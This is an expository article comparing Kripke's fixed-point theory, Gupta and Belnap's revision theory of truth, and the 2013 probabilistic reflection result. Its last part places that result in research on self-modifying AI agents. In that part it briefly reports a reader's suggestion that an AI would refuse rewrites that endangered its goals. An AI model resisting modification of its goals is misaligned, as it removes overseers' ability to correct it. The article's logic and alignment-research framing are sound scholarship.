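# The revision theory of truth, Kripke's fixed points and probabilistic reflection: three accounts of self-referential reasoning

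## The liar sentence, Tarski's theorem and Kripke's fixed points

Self-referential reasoning is reasoning about sentences or beliefs that are about themselves. The standard problem case is the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", traditionally credited to the Greek logician Eubulides. If the sentence is true, then it is not, and if it is not true, then it is. Modern logicians treat this as a question about whether a language can contain a word that means "true" for all of its own sentences. The logician Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a language with ordinary logic and enough arithmetic cannot. In 1975 Saul Kripke got around this result by leaving some sentences without a truth value. Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap kept every sentence either true or false, and modelled how a reasoner keeps revising guesses about which is which. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello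 Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász turned from truth to probability. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

### From one T-biconditional to a contradiction

What must a word do to count as meaning "true"? Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, proposed a test. An adequate definition has to imply every sentence of the form

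"A" is true if and only if A.

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The quotation marks on the left form a name for the sentence, which is then used on the right to talk about snow. Logicians call sentences of this form T-biconditionals, and they seem to be the least we could require of a truth predicate. Tarski regarded each one as a partial definition of truth that explains what it means for a single sentence to be true.

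Now let λ be a name for the sentence "λ is not true". The contradiction takes four steps.

1. "λ is not true" is true if and only if λ is not true. This is a T-biconditional.
2. λ = "λ is not true". This is just the fact about what λ names.
3. λ is true if and only if λ is not true. This follows by putting λ for its equal on the left of step 1.
4. Either λ is true or it is not. If it is, step 3 makes it not true. If it is not, step 3 makes it true. So λ is both true and not true.

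In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a language that allows all four steps also lets us prove sentences unrelated to λ, such as 1 = 0.

Calling the sentence neither true nor false would deal with "this sentence is false", but not with λ, because whatever is neither true nor false is not true, and that is the condition λ states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) concludes that anyone who wants gaps between truth and falsity must also say something unusual about how "not" behaves in them.

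In the 1975 paper discussed below, Kripke defends step 2, which may look like the suspicious one, by letting "Jack" name the sentence "Jack is short". We can name a string of words before we understand it, and the result here is a meaningful, true sentence about itself. The paradox can also arise without a sentence that mentions itself. In *Truth and Proof*, Tarski imagines a book of 100 pages with one sentence on each. The sentence on each page up to 99 says that the sentence on the next page is true, and the sentence on page 100 says that the one on page 1 is false, so the liar argument still works but takes more steps.

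### The diagonal lemma

Having no names for sentences does not rule out liar sentences in a language that has arithmetic. For any property such a language can express, some sentence of the language is equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. This result is the diagonal lemma, which grew out of Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness.

The trick is to let numbers stand in for sentences. Give each formula a code number. Some formulas have a blank in them, such as "x is even". Define an operation d on numbers as follows: take the formula with code n, write the numeral for n into its blank, and let d(n) be the code of the result. This is a mechanical calculation, so the language of arithmetic can describe it. Now pick any property Q and look at the formula "d(x) has Q". It has a code, say k. Writing k into the blank gives the sentence

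d(k) has Q.

But d(k) is, by definition, the code of the result of writing k into formula k, and that result is the sentence just displayed. The sentence therefore ascribes Q to its own code. It refers to itself through an arithmetical description, without using a word like "this" or a name given by stipulation.

If Q is "is not true", the sentence is a liar. If Q is "is true", it is a truth-teller, a sentence that says of itself that it is true. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, concluded that self-referential sentences are "as incontestably legitimate as arithmetic itself". This is hard to dispute, because a ban on them would have to forbid adding and multiplying.

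### Tarski's theorem and the hierarchy of languages

Tarski's theorem follows from the diagonal lemma. Suppose some formula True(x) of a classical language with arithmetic satisfied all the T-biconditionals for that language. The diagonal lemma, applied to "not True(x)", gives a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true". But the T-biconditional for L makes L equivalent to "L is true". These equivalences contradict each other, so no such formula exists. In particular, no arithmetical formula defines the set of codes of true arithmetical sentences.

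Tarski's theorem requires a language with arithmetic or some equally good way of describing sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) works through some very small languages whose only predicate is "true". Each has a ground model, which interprets everything except that word. If the language's one special name refers to a truth-teller, exactly two classical interpretations of "true" satisfy every T-biconditional, one making the truth-teller true and the other making it false. If the name refers to a liar, no classical interpretation does. Tarski's own statement that any language able to talk about its own truth is inconsistent under ordinary logic was therefore a little too strong.

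Tarski kept the ordinary laws of logic and gave up the assumption that a language can contain its own truth predicate. The truth predicate for one language, the object language, belongs to a richer language, the metalanguage, which contains the object language and can name all its sentences. The truth predicate for the metalanguage belongs to a third language, and so on. "It is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4" then contains two different predicates, true₂ and true₁. The liar sentence can't be formed in any of these languages, because none has a predicate for truth in that same language.

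This is safe, and for formal work often sufficient. As an account of ordinary speech it runs into trouble, which Kripke brought out with examples from Watergate. Suppose Jones says:

Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false.

Normally one checks Jones's claim that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false by going through those assertions. But suppose they divide evenly into true and false except for one, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", and suppose Jones has said nothing else on the subject. If Jones is right, Nixon's remaining assertion must be false, so Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, Nixon's remaining assertion is false, which makes most of his assertions false, so Jones is right. Neither man need have noticed the paradox, because nothing in the grammar or meaning of Jones's remark reveals it, and the same words would not have been paradoxical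 if Nixon had said something else. Kripke concludes that no test of form will separate the paradoxical sentences from the rest.

English also has only one word "true". A defender of the hierarchy can reply that speakers attach an unspoken subscript to it, high enough to cover whatever they mean to talk about. Kripke answers that speakers usually don't know how high that is. Sometimes no choice of levels works. Suppose John Dean, Nixon's White House counsel, says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's remark, so each remark would need a higher level than the other. Yet a listener can often work out which remarks are true. If Dean has said at least one true thing about Watergate, Nixon's claim is false, and if everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, Dean's claim is true. Quantifying over the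 levels does not help, because the liar paradox can be restated using the predicate "true at some level".

### Kripke's construction

Tarski proved his theorem for languages in which every predicate is either true or false of each thing. Kripke did not read it as a general ban on languages that contain their own truth predicate, and he dropped the assumption for that one predicate.

Interpret "true" by two sets of sentences with no member in common: an extension E, the sentences of which "true" holds, and an antiextension A, those of which it fails. For any sentence in neither set, "true" is undefined. The rest of the language keeps its ordinary interpretation, the ground model. Compound sentences follow the strong Kleene rules, named after the logician Stephen Kleene. The negation of a true sentence is false, the negation of a false one is true, and the negation of an undefined one is undefined.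 For "and" and "or" the order of the parts makes no difference, so six rows suffice:

| P | Q | P and Q | P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | undefined | undefined | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| undefined | false | false | undefined |
| false | false | false | false |

A compound sentence gets a truth value as soon as the values of its parts determine one. "Everything is F" is true if every instance is true, false if at least one is false, and otherwise undefined. People call this a three-valued logic, though Kripke objected to the description because "undefined" marks the absence of a value, much as division by zero yields no number.

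The construction starts with E and A both empty, so no sentence counts as true or false. We evaluate every sentence of the language using these sets, then put the sentences that come out true into a new E and those that come out false, along with everything that is not a sentence, into a new A. We then repeat the process with the new sets. The first infinite stage comes after all the finite ones. Its E is the union of all the earlier Es, its A is the union of all the earlier As, and the process continues from there.

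The construction depends on the rules being monotonic, meaning that when E and A grow, every sentence that already had a value keeps it. This holds because replacing an "undefined" input in the table with "true" or "false" never changes an output that was already true or false. Stage 0 is empty, so stage 1 contains it. By monotonicity, stage 2 then contains stage 1, stage 3 contains stage 2, and the sets never shrink.

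These sets cannot grow forever, because they can only draw on the sentences of the language. Eventually they reach a fixed point, where another evaluation adds nothing. There, a sentence and the claim that it is true always have the same status: both true, both false or both undefined. The language therefore contains its own truth predicate. When the ground model is ordinary arithmetic, Kripke reports, the process reaches a fixed point at the first nonrecursive ordinal, far beyond the first infinite stage.

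This fixed point is also the least one. Any other fixed point F contains stage 0, which is empty. If F contains some stage, it also contains the next, because evaluation preserves containment and evaluating F gives back F. Pooling stages contained in F gives a stage that is also contained in F. Hence every sentence that becomes true or false in the process has the same value in every fixed point. Kripke calls such sentences grounded.

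### Four sentences under the rules

"Snow is white" does not contain the word "true", so the first evaluation settles it and it enters E at stage 1. "'Snow is white' is true" enters at stage 2, and each further "is true" adds one stage. The claim that every sentence in this series is true comes out true only at the first infinite stage. The predicate is the same throughout, and the facts determine each sentence's level. Nixon's and Dean's claims get the verdicts a listener would give them. Nixon's sweeping claim enters A one stage after Dean's true statement enters E, and Dean's own sweeping claim can become true only after that.

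The liar λ starts out in neither E nor A, so "λ is true" is undefined. Its negation, which is λ itself, is therefore undefined too, and λ stays out of both sets at every later stage. No fixed point can contain λ in either set, whatever the starting point. If λ were in E, "λ is true" would be true and its negation, λ, would be false, so λ would have to be in A as well, but the two sets may not overlap. If λ were in A, it would have to be in E as well, for the same reason. Kripke defines a paradoxical sentence as one that is undefined in every fixed point, so the liar is paradoxical.

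The truth-teller is also undefined in the least fixed point, since nothing gives it a value. But if the process starts with the truth-teller alone in E, it evaluates as true and stays in E, and the stages grow as before until they reach a fixed point where it is true. If it starts in A instead, it ends up false. Both are consistent uses of the word "true", and nothing favours one over the other. Kripke could thus define precisely the difference between the liar and the truth-teller, which had been a matter of intuition. Walsh (2024), in *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth*, describes this difference in terms of possibility, where the truth-teller can have a truth value but need not, and the liar cannot.

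Under the strong Kleene rules, there are infinitely many independent truth-tellers, and hence as many fixed points as there are real numbers, however one assigns code numbers to sentences. Cain and Damnjanovic (1991) recall this result in *On the Weak Kleene Scheme in Kripke's Theory of Truth*. They show that under the weak Kleene rules, which make a compound sentence undefined if any part is, the number of fixed points depends on the coding and can be as low as one. This seems a good reason to prefer the strong rules. Kripke made no final choice of rules, and any monotone scheme yields a least fixed point.

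From outside the language, we can see that the liar is not true, but we cannot assert this within the language, because "λ is not true" is the liar itself and is undefined. The liar's T-biconditional is undefined too. Kripke considered "closing off" the predicate by making it false of everything outside E. We can then assert that λ is not true, but the predicate no longer expresses truth for the language that contains it. "The ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us," Kripke wrote. Some philosophers, including Vann McGee and Scott Soames, hold that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact that a truth predicate need not express. Gupta and Belnap object separately that three-valued theories leave undefined some sentences that ordinary reasoning settles.

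### From truth to belief

The diagonal lemma works for any property the language can express, not only truth, so an agent that can represent its own probabilities can form a sentence π equivalent to "my probability for π is below 1/2". Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, gives an everyday example, adapted from Hilary Greaves, in which Alice will get a promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2. Suppose the agent obeys the probability axioms, is certain of the equivalence and, whenever it gives a sentence probability x, is certain that it does. If its probability for π is below 1/2, it is certain of this and therefore certain of π, so its probability for π should have been 1. If its probability for π is 1/2 or more, it is certain of this and therefore certain that π is false, so its probability for π should have been 0.

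## How the revision theory of truth works

The revision theory describes what happens if we keep reasoning about the liar and every other sentence at the same time, whereas most theories of truth look for the step where the reasoning about the liar goes wrong. Some sentences settle on the same truth value wherever the reasoning starts, and others never settle.

Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger reached this idea independently, and both published it in 1982. Belnap responded to Gupta in *Gupta's rule of revision theory of truth* (1982), which he wrote as comments for a philosophy meeting in December 1981. Gupta and Belnap then wrote *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1993), which is still the standard work.

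### The revision rule

A ground model leaves "true" uninterpreted, and a hypothesis supplies the missing part by guesswork. It assigns true or false to every sentence, and the sentences it marks true serve for the time being as the ones to which "true" applies. A ground model M and a hypothesis h together make up an ordinary classical interpretation of the whole language, M + h, in which every sentence has a value. The revision rule, written τ, gathers these values into the next hypothesis:

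τ(h)(S) = the value of sentence S in M + h.

There are no gaps at any stage, unlike in Kripke's construction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with four sentences, of which X is a liar:

- A: B is true or C is true.
- B: A is true.
- C: A is not true.
- X: X is not true.

Suppose we start by guessing that B is true and the other three are false. Under this guess "B is true or C is true" holds, so A becomes true. "A is true" fails, so B becomes false. "A is not true" and "X is not true" both hold, so C and X become true. Repeating the procedure gives this table:

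| Sentence | Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | false | true | true | true | true |
| B | true | false | true | true | true |
| C | false | true | false | false | false |
| X | false | true | false | true | false |

A, B and C end up with the same values from any other start. Whatever the first guess about A, one revision makes either B or C true. The second revision therefore makes A true, and from the third revision on, B is true and C is false. Informal reasoning leads to the same values. A is either true or not, and in both cases B or C is true, so A is true. Kripke's least fixed point leaves all three undefined, because A can't get a value before B or C does, and they can't get one before A does. One of Kripke's larger fixed points contains the right values, but the construction never reaches it from an empty start.

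The liar changes value at every revision. A truth-teller keeps whatever value the first guess gave it, so it is stable in every series of revisions, but true in some and false in others.

### Why the process goes past the finite stages

Let S₀ be a logical truth, S₁ be "S₀ is true", S₂ be "S₁ is true", and so on without end. Let U be "every sentence in this series is true". If we start by guessing that all of these sentences are false, S₀ becomes true at stage 1, S₁ at stage 2 and S₂ at stage 3, and each then stays true. At every finite stage some later member of the series is still false, so U is false. U is plainly correct, but it would never become true in a process with only finite stages.

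Gupta and Belnap therefore continue the process through the ordinal numbers, which extend the counting numbers past the finite. The first ordinal after all the finite ones is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, up to ω + ω and beyond. Each Sₙ is true from some finite stage onward, so every Sₙ is true in the hypothesis at ω. The revision at ω + 1 then makes U true, and U stays true at every later stage.

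The revision rule cannot produce the hypothesis at ω, because no stage comes immediately before it. The same goes for ω + ω and every other limit ordinal, so the theory needs a separate policy for these stages. Everyone agrees that a sentence which has settled on a value by then should keep it. For sentences that have not settled, such as the liar, there are three main proposals:

| Policy | Value of an unsettled sentence at a limit stage |
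|---|---|
| Herzberger (1982) | false |
| Gupta (1982) | whatever the starting hypothesis gave it |
| Gupta and Belnap (1993) | either value, by free choice |

A revision sequence is a series of hypotheses, one for each ordinal, that follows the revision rule at every ordinary step and the chosen policy at the limits. Under the 1993 policy, a single starting hypothesis usually leads to many sequences.

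The choice of policy matters once a language has two unconnected liars, X and Y. Under Herzberger's policy, both are false at ω, both are true at ω + 1, and they change together from then on, so "X is true if and only if Y is true" eventually becomes permanently true whatever the first guess. Under Gupta's 1982 policy, they either always agree or always disagree, depending on whether the first guess gave them the same value. The 1993 policy allows free choice at limits, so they can agree up to ω and disagree afterwards. This seems the best argument for the 1993 policy, since a verdict that holds in all of its sequences cannot be due to one arbitrary rule about limits.

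### Stable truth, nearly stable truth and three theories

A sentence is stably true in a revision sequence if it is true at every stage from some stage on. Given a ground model, Gupta and Belnap's theory T\* accepts a sentence if that sentence is stably true in every revision sequence. In the example above, T\* accepts A, B and the negation of C. It accepts neither the liar nor its negation, and the same holds for a truth-teller.

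T\* fails to validate some laws that look obvious, such as this one:

The negation of a sentence is true if and only if the sentence is not true.

At a limit stage neither the liar nor its negation has settled, so the free-choice policy allows a hypothesis that marks both true. The law fails for the liar under that hypothesis, so it is false at the next stage. The law is true again one stage later, because the hypothesis then comes from evaluating a classical interpretation, in which exactly one of the two sentences is true. But this can happen after every limit, so the law never becomes stable.

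Gupta and Belnap's second theory, T#, allows these lapses. A sentence is nearly stably true if, from some stage on, it is false only within finite stretches just after limit stages. T# accepts every sentence that is nearly stably true in every revision sequence. It therefore validates the law for negation, and the laws that "P and Q" is true if and only if both P and Q are, and that "P or Q" is true if and only if at least one of them is. T\* validates none of these three laws in general.

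T# also has a serious drawback, as another of the encyclopedia's examples shows. In an endless list of sentences, L₀ is "some sentence on this list is not true", L₁ is "L₀ is true", L₂ is "L₁ is true", and so on. If all of them start out false, they become true one after another until all are true at ω. That makes L₀ false at ω + 1. At the next stage L₀ is true again but L₁ is false, then L₂, and the single false value moves along the list until all the sentences are true again at ω + ω. L₀ is nearly stably true in every revision sequence, and so is each later sentence, because it repeats the value of the one before it a stage late. T# therefore includes the claim that some sentence on the list is not true, as well as the claim, for each sentence on the list, that it is true. Any finite number of these claims are consistent, but they cannot all be correct.

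A third theory, Tᶜ, goes back to plain stability but allows only hypotheses that mark a complete and consistent set of sentences true. This rules out marking the liar and its negation both true. The three laws then hold at every stage after the first guess. Gupta and Belnap did not say which of T\*, T# and Tᶜ they preferred. That is awkward for an account of what "true" means, because the three theories differ on basic laws of truth.

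### Truth as a circular concept

Gupta and Belnap hold that truth behaves like this because it is a circular concept, one whose definition uses the concept itself. Logic textbooks forbid circular definitions, but such a definition can still settle many cases. Suppose, adapting a formula from the encyclopedia, that we define a "sound" book as one that has no critics, or has won a prize, or has critics and is sound. To apply the definition, we guess which books are sound and then check each book against the three conditions. Prizewinners and books without critics count as sound whatever we guessed. A criticised book without a prize counts as sound only if we guessed that it was, so the definition leaves its status open.

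In the revision theory, each T-biconditional is part of the definition of "true". For example, "'Snow is white' is true" means by definition that snow is white. The definition is circular because some of the sentences it covers themselves contain "true". Taken together, the biconditionals provide a revision rule, which takes any guess about which sentences are true and gives the next guess, rather than a fixed set of true sentences. Gupta and Belnap therefore identify this rule with the meaning of "true", or more exactly with what they call its signification in a given situation.

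The ground model completely determines this rule, which is an advantage if we think the facts about truth should depend only on what the other words mean and how the world is. In Kripke's theory, a truth-teller can be true, false or undefined in the same ground model. A defender of Kripke could reply that only one fixed point, perhaps the least, is correct. Michael Kremer argues that this reply gives up the idea behind fixed points, which is that there is no more to truth than being able to assert that a sentence is true exactly when we can assert the sentence, and to deny that it is true exactly when we can deny the sentence. *Notes to The Revision Theory of Truth* (Kremer and Rivello, 2023) cites this objection and adds that Kripke endorsed Michael Kremer's understanding of the theory in correspondence. Aladdin Yaqub agrees that truth is circular but doubts that the revision theory does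 any better here. In a 1993 book, he argues that revision has to start from some hypothesis about truth, which the ground model does not provide.

Reading the biconditionals as definitions also keeps the liar from producing a contradiction. Gupta and Standefer (2017), in *Conditionals in Theories of Truth*, describe a calculus, C₀, in which each formula has a stage number. We may infer P at stage 4 from "'P' is true" at stage 5, and vice versa. Ordinary logic applies only among formulas with the same number. If the liar is true at stage 5, then it was not true at stage 4, which is not a contradiction.

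Earlier versions of the theory had no conditional with which a language could state these rules for itself. Gupta and Standefer add two:

- The step-down conditional, "if P, then Q", is true at a stage unless P is true at that stage and Q was false at the stage before. It expresses "if 'P' is true, then P".
- The step-up conditional is true at a stage unless P was true at the stage before and Q is false now. It expresses "if P, then 'P' is true".

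With these readings, a language can affirm all of its own T-biconditionals, including the liar's. But "if P, then P" is no longer a law for either conditional, since P may change value between stages. Gupta and Standefer accept this because requiring the law would turn both conditionals back into the ordinary one, which makes the liar's biconditional a contradiction. It is debatable whether English "if" ever works this way, but they argue that it does when it connects a defined word with its definition.

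In *The Concept of Truth*, Gupta (2026) extends the project from paradox to metaphysics. He starts from what the concept does in everyday thinking, argues for a particular logic of truth, and uses it against deflationism, the view that truth has only a logical role. For example, it lets us say "everything she told you is true" instead of repeating it all. Deflationists often add that "'snow is white' is true" has the same content as "snow is white", and Gupta replies that such claims hold only within limits. Hartry Field had objected that truth could not be used to generalise in this way unless P and "'P' is true" were interchangeable everywhere. *Intersubstitutivity principles and the generalization function of truth* (2018) answers that a more limited interchangeability is enough, which allows us to keep classical logic. Gupta also argues in the book that metaphysicians who ask what reality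 is like could just as well say they are asking what truth is like.

### The case against three-valued theories

Gupta and Belnap's main argument against Kripke's approach is that it restricts which words a language can contain. Kripke's fixed points exist because the negation in his language leaves an undefined sentence undefined. Suppose we add a stronger negation, which makes a sentence true if the original is false or undefined, and false if the original is true. A liar sentence that uses this negation becomes false if it is true, and true if it is false or undefined, so the language has no fixed point. Yet the strong negation seems easy to understand, since we have just explained it in a sentence.

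Gupta and Belnap conclude that three-valued theories handle only a weak liar. If negation sends undefined to undefined, the liar can be undefined without contradiction, and in their view it "ceases to be intuitively paradoxical". The real liar is a paradox because evaluation overturns every guess about its truth value, and revision sequences describe this behaviour.

Kripke has a partial defence, because he regards "undefined" as the lack of a truth value and so need not accept a connective that treats it as a third value. But this does not let him say, within the language, that the liar is not true. Revision theorists also have a problem with expressive power. They define "stably true in every revision sequence" from outside the language. Suppose the ground model contained a predicate for this property, and consider a sentence that says of itself that it lacks the property. If it has the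 property, it is false at every stage after the first guess, so it lacks the property. If it lacks the property, it is true at all those stages, so it has the property. No ground model can therefore interpret such a predicate correctly, and to this extent the revision theory also relies on a richer metalanguage.

Another complaint is that gaps appear even in languages without any vicious self-reference. "Everything is either true or not true" is undefined in Kripke's least fixed point under the strong Kleene rules, whatever the rest of the language is like. The sentence applies to itself, so it cannot become true until it already has a value. Gupta and Standefer's more everyday example, "If everything Fred says is true, then everything Fred says is true", looks like a logical truth but can also be undefined under these rules. In the revision theory, both sentences are true at every stage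 after the first guess, because each hypothesis is classical.

Philip Kremer's *How Truth Behaves When There's No Vicious Reference* (2010) examines the general claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote summarises the result. Many three-valued theories treat truth classically when there is no vicious reference, including one that uses a variant of the supervaluation scheme, which counts a sentence as true if it holds under every admissible classical way of filling the gaps. T\* also treats truth classically in these cases, but Kremer argues that T# does not. If he is right, the complaint applies to the strong Kleene rules more than to gaps, and Gupta and Belnap cannot claim this advantage for T#, the theory that validates the laws for "not", "and" and "or".

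### Unconnected liars and missing axioms

The 1993 policy permits, but doesn't require, sequences in which two unconnected liars, X and Y, always have the same value. This happens when they start with the same value and receive the same value at every limit. "X is true if and only if Y is true" is then stably true in that sequence. Yaqub calls this an artifact of the method and proposes constraints under which the acceptable values at one limit stage depend on the values at others. The objection is only a limited problem for T\*, which accepts only what is stable in every sequence and so never accepts the biconditional. It matters more on Yaqub's own view, which seems to make the meaning of "true" depend on one particular sequence.

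A harder problem is that revision has no complete logic. Gupta and Belnap extended T\* and T# to circular definitions, producing the systems S\* and S#. They asked whether, for each definition, some set of axioms and rules would yield all the sentences valid in these systems. Philip Kremer proved in 1993 that some definitions have no such set. He showed that revision can define every concept that has an inductive definition, meaning one that builds up its instances in stages. He used this to find a circular definition whose valid sentences are at least as complex as the class Π¹₂. Questions in this class have the form "for every set of numbers, is there another set such that a certain arithmetical condition holds?" No computer program could list all the correct answers, even with unlimited time. Aldo Antonelli later showed that the complexity goes no higher than Π¹₂.

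In practice, a reasoner can use only part of the logic. Gupta and Standefer report that C₀ is sound and complete in S# for what they call finite definitions. For these, in any ground model, there is a fixed number of revisions after which every hypothesis is in a finite loop, so infinite stages are unnecessary. The values of A, B, C and X above do this, repeating every two stages after at most three revisions. For other definitions, C₀ still proves only sentences that are valid in S#, but not all of them. Kremer's theorem concerns circular definitions in general, and the 2023 version of the encyclopedia entry lists a related question about truth itself as open: how complex is the set of sentences that T\* or T# accepts in every ground model?

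## Probabilistic reflection: a probability function that describes itself

The probabilistic approach grew out of a question about software that rewrites itself. Suppose an agent acts only after proving the action is safe, and is deciding whether to hand its work to a successor that follows the same policy. A successor worth building will find proofs the agent hasn't thought of, so the agent has to trust them in advance instead of checking each one. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use the term "Vingean reflection" for the study of reliable reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner.

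### The Löbian obstacle

To trust the successor's proofs, the agent must prove statements of the form "if the successor proves θ, then θ". As *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* explains, Löb's theorem implies that a reasonable theory T of arithmetic can prove "if T proves θ, then θ" only when T already proves θ. So if the agent and its successor both reason in T, the agent can prove such a statement only when it can already prove θ itself.

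The agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory, if T proves that theory sound. That successor can approve one with an even weaker theory, so each generation can prove less than the one before. This is the Löbian obstacle, and Yudkowsky gave it as the reason for the work when he announced the 2013 result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. One reader asked why we shouldn't leave the problem to the AI, which would have a strong reason to refuse a rewrite that endangered its goals. Another replied that an AI this cautious would get nothing done, so people would build something they understood less well.

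Kripke's language contains its own truth predicate, but Christiano and his co-authors found it unsatisfying. In the draft that MIRI published, they object that such a language has no predicate for being undefined and sets no bound on how many sentences are undefined. Many properties that matter for self-reference, not just paradoxical ones, are undefined. They considered probabilities a smaller sacrifice, because we already have to treat most meaningful claims as uncertain.

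### Coherence and the failure of exact self-description

Let P be a function that gives every sentence of a language a number from 0 to 1. P is coherent if it matches some probability distribution over complete consistent theories, where a complete theory contains either each sentence or its negation. P(φ) is then the chance that a theory drawn from the distribution contains φ. Three conditions are together equivalent to coherence:

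- Every logical truth has probability 1.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

To see why they suffice, we can build a theory at random by going through all the sentences in some order and skipping any that the theory so far already settles. We add each remaining sentence with probability equal to its conditional probability given the theory so far, and otherwise add its negation. The finished theory is complete and consistent, and it contains φ with probability P(φ). Readers of *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, which works through this construction, noticed that the draft's own axioms did not clearly guarantee the second condition.

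We fix a base theory T, such as ordinary arithmetic, and require P to give every sentence of T probability 1. We then add a new symbol Pr to the language so that sentences can mention probabilities, with Pr('φ') meant to stand for the number P(φ). Coherence alone does not guarantee this meaning, because a coherent function can give φ probability 1 and give "Pr('φ') = 1" probability 0.

The obvious remedy is to require, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

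a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Pr('φ') < b) = 1.

No coherent function can meet this requirement. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence K equivalent to "Pr('K') < 1". If P(K) is below 1, the requirement gives "Pr('K') < 1" probability 1, so P(K) = 1. But if P(K) = 1, then "Pr('K') < 1" also has probability 1, and the requirement read from right to left makes P(K) less than 1. In *How to express self-referential probability*, Campbell-Moore avoids the problem by restating such requirements with a truth predicate. Christiano and his co-authors instead keep only one direction of the requirement.

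### The reflection principle and the 0.3 sentence

The reflection principle of 2013 says:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr('φ') < b) = 1.

A converse follows from it, with closed intervals in place of open ones:

If P(a ≤ Pr('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

If P(φ) were below a, the principle would give "Pr('φ') < a" probability 1, leaving probability 0 for the closed interval from a to b. The same argument works if P(φ) is above b. One reader of Yudkowsky's post worried that a one-way principle would let P endorse too many statements about itself, and the converse largely answers this. P describes its own values correctly to any finite precision and can be wrong only about exact boundaries. One of the draft's authors compared this to programming, where it is unwise to rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

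Let G be the sentence "Pr('G') < 0.3". If P(G) were above 0.3, the reflection principle would give "Pr('G') > 0.3" probability 1. G would then have probability 0, which is not above 0.3. If P(G) were below 0.3, the principle would give "Pr('G') < 0.3", which is G itself, probability 1, which is not below 0.3. So P(G) must be 0.3, and at that value the principle doesn't require either "Pr('G') < 0.3" or "Pr('G') > 0.3" to have probability 1.

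Since G has probability 0.3, so does the statement that Pr('G') is below 0.3. But P gives probability 1 to "0.2999 < Pr('G') < 0.3001", and to the same claim for every narrower rational interval around 0.3. So with probability 0.3, Pr('G') is below 0.3 by less than any positive rational number, and with probability 0.7 it is either exactly 0.3 or above it by a similarly tiny amount.

In a model where G holds, the gap between Pr('G') and 0.3 is positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. Dividing 1 by the gap gives a number larger than every ordinary whole number, so the model's arithmetic must include nonstandard numbers.

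A commenter on the post showed that the problem extends beyond the models where G holds. Let Z be "Pr('Z') = 0". If P(Z) were positive, it would exceed some 1/n, so the principle would give "Pr('Z') > 1/n" probability 1, and Z would have probability 0, a contradiction. So P(Z) = 0, and the principle then implies that, with probability 1, Pr('Z') is greater than 0 but smaller than every 1/n. P therefore gives no weight to the standard model or to any theory true of it under a literal reading of Pr. P also gives probability 1 to the false statement that its probability for Z is greater than 0.

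The argument relies on countable additivity, which implies that if each of infinitely many statements has probability 1, they all hold with probability 1. A distribution that is only finitely additive can satisfy a version of the reflection principle and put all its weight on theories with standard arithmetic. But then "Pr('Z') < 1/n" has probability 1 for each n, while the probability that all these statements hold is 0.

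Let H be the truth-teller "Pr('H') ≥ 1/2". If P(H) is above 1/2, the reflection principle gives "Pr('H') > 1/2" probability 1, so P(H) must be 1. Similar reasoning shows that if P(H) is below 1/2, it must be 0. P(H) can also be exactly 1/2, in which case the self-described value is infinitesimally below 1/2 with probability 1/2. The possible values are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1, much as Kripke's truth-teller could be false, undefined or true. In classical logic, by contrast, any sentence that asserts its own provability is provable, by Löb's theorem.

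*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* describes a failed attempt to rule out two of the three values with a version of Löb's theorem. Pick any sentence θ, such as "Santa Claus exists", and let L be the sentence "if Pr('L') > 0, then Pr('θ') = 1". Suppose P(L) is positive. Then "Pr('L') > 0" has probability 1, so "Pr('θ') = 1" has positive probability, and by the converse principle P(θ) = 1. This shows that if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1, which is L's claim about P. At this point in Löb's original proof, the theory can prove L and then θ. The corresponding step fails here because L makes an exact claim, and the reflection principle covers only open intervals. If P(θ) is below 1, then P assigns L probability 0 even though L describes P correctly.

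### Why such a function exists

The proof that some function satisfies the reflection principle treats each coherent function as a point, with one coordinate for each sentence. Let A be the set of coherent functions that give T probability 1. A is convex because a weighted average of two functions in A is also in A. It is also compact, which roughly means that a sequence of points in A can't escape to infinity or converge to a point outside A.

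The reflection axioms of a function P in A are all the sentences "a < Pr('φ') < b" for which P(φ) lies between a and b. Let f(P) be the set of functions in A that assign probability 1 to all these axioms. We want a function P that belongs to f(P), because it assigns probability 1 to its own reflection axioms.

The set f(P) is never empty. If we take a model of T and interpret Pr by the values of P, all of P's reflection axioms hold in that model, so f(P) contains the function that assigns 1 to every sentence true in the model and 0 to every other sentence. This function need not be P. Like A, f(P) is convex.

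The last requirement is that f has a closed graph. Suppose the functions Pₙ approach P, the functions Qₙ approach Q, and each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ). We must show that Q is in f(P). If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) for all large n. For those n, Qₙ assigns probability 1 to "a < Pr('φ') < b", so Q does too. This step can fail with closed intervals, because P(φ) may equal a while every Pₙ(φ) lies just below a.

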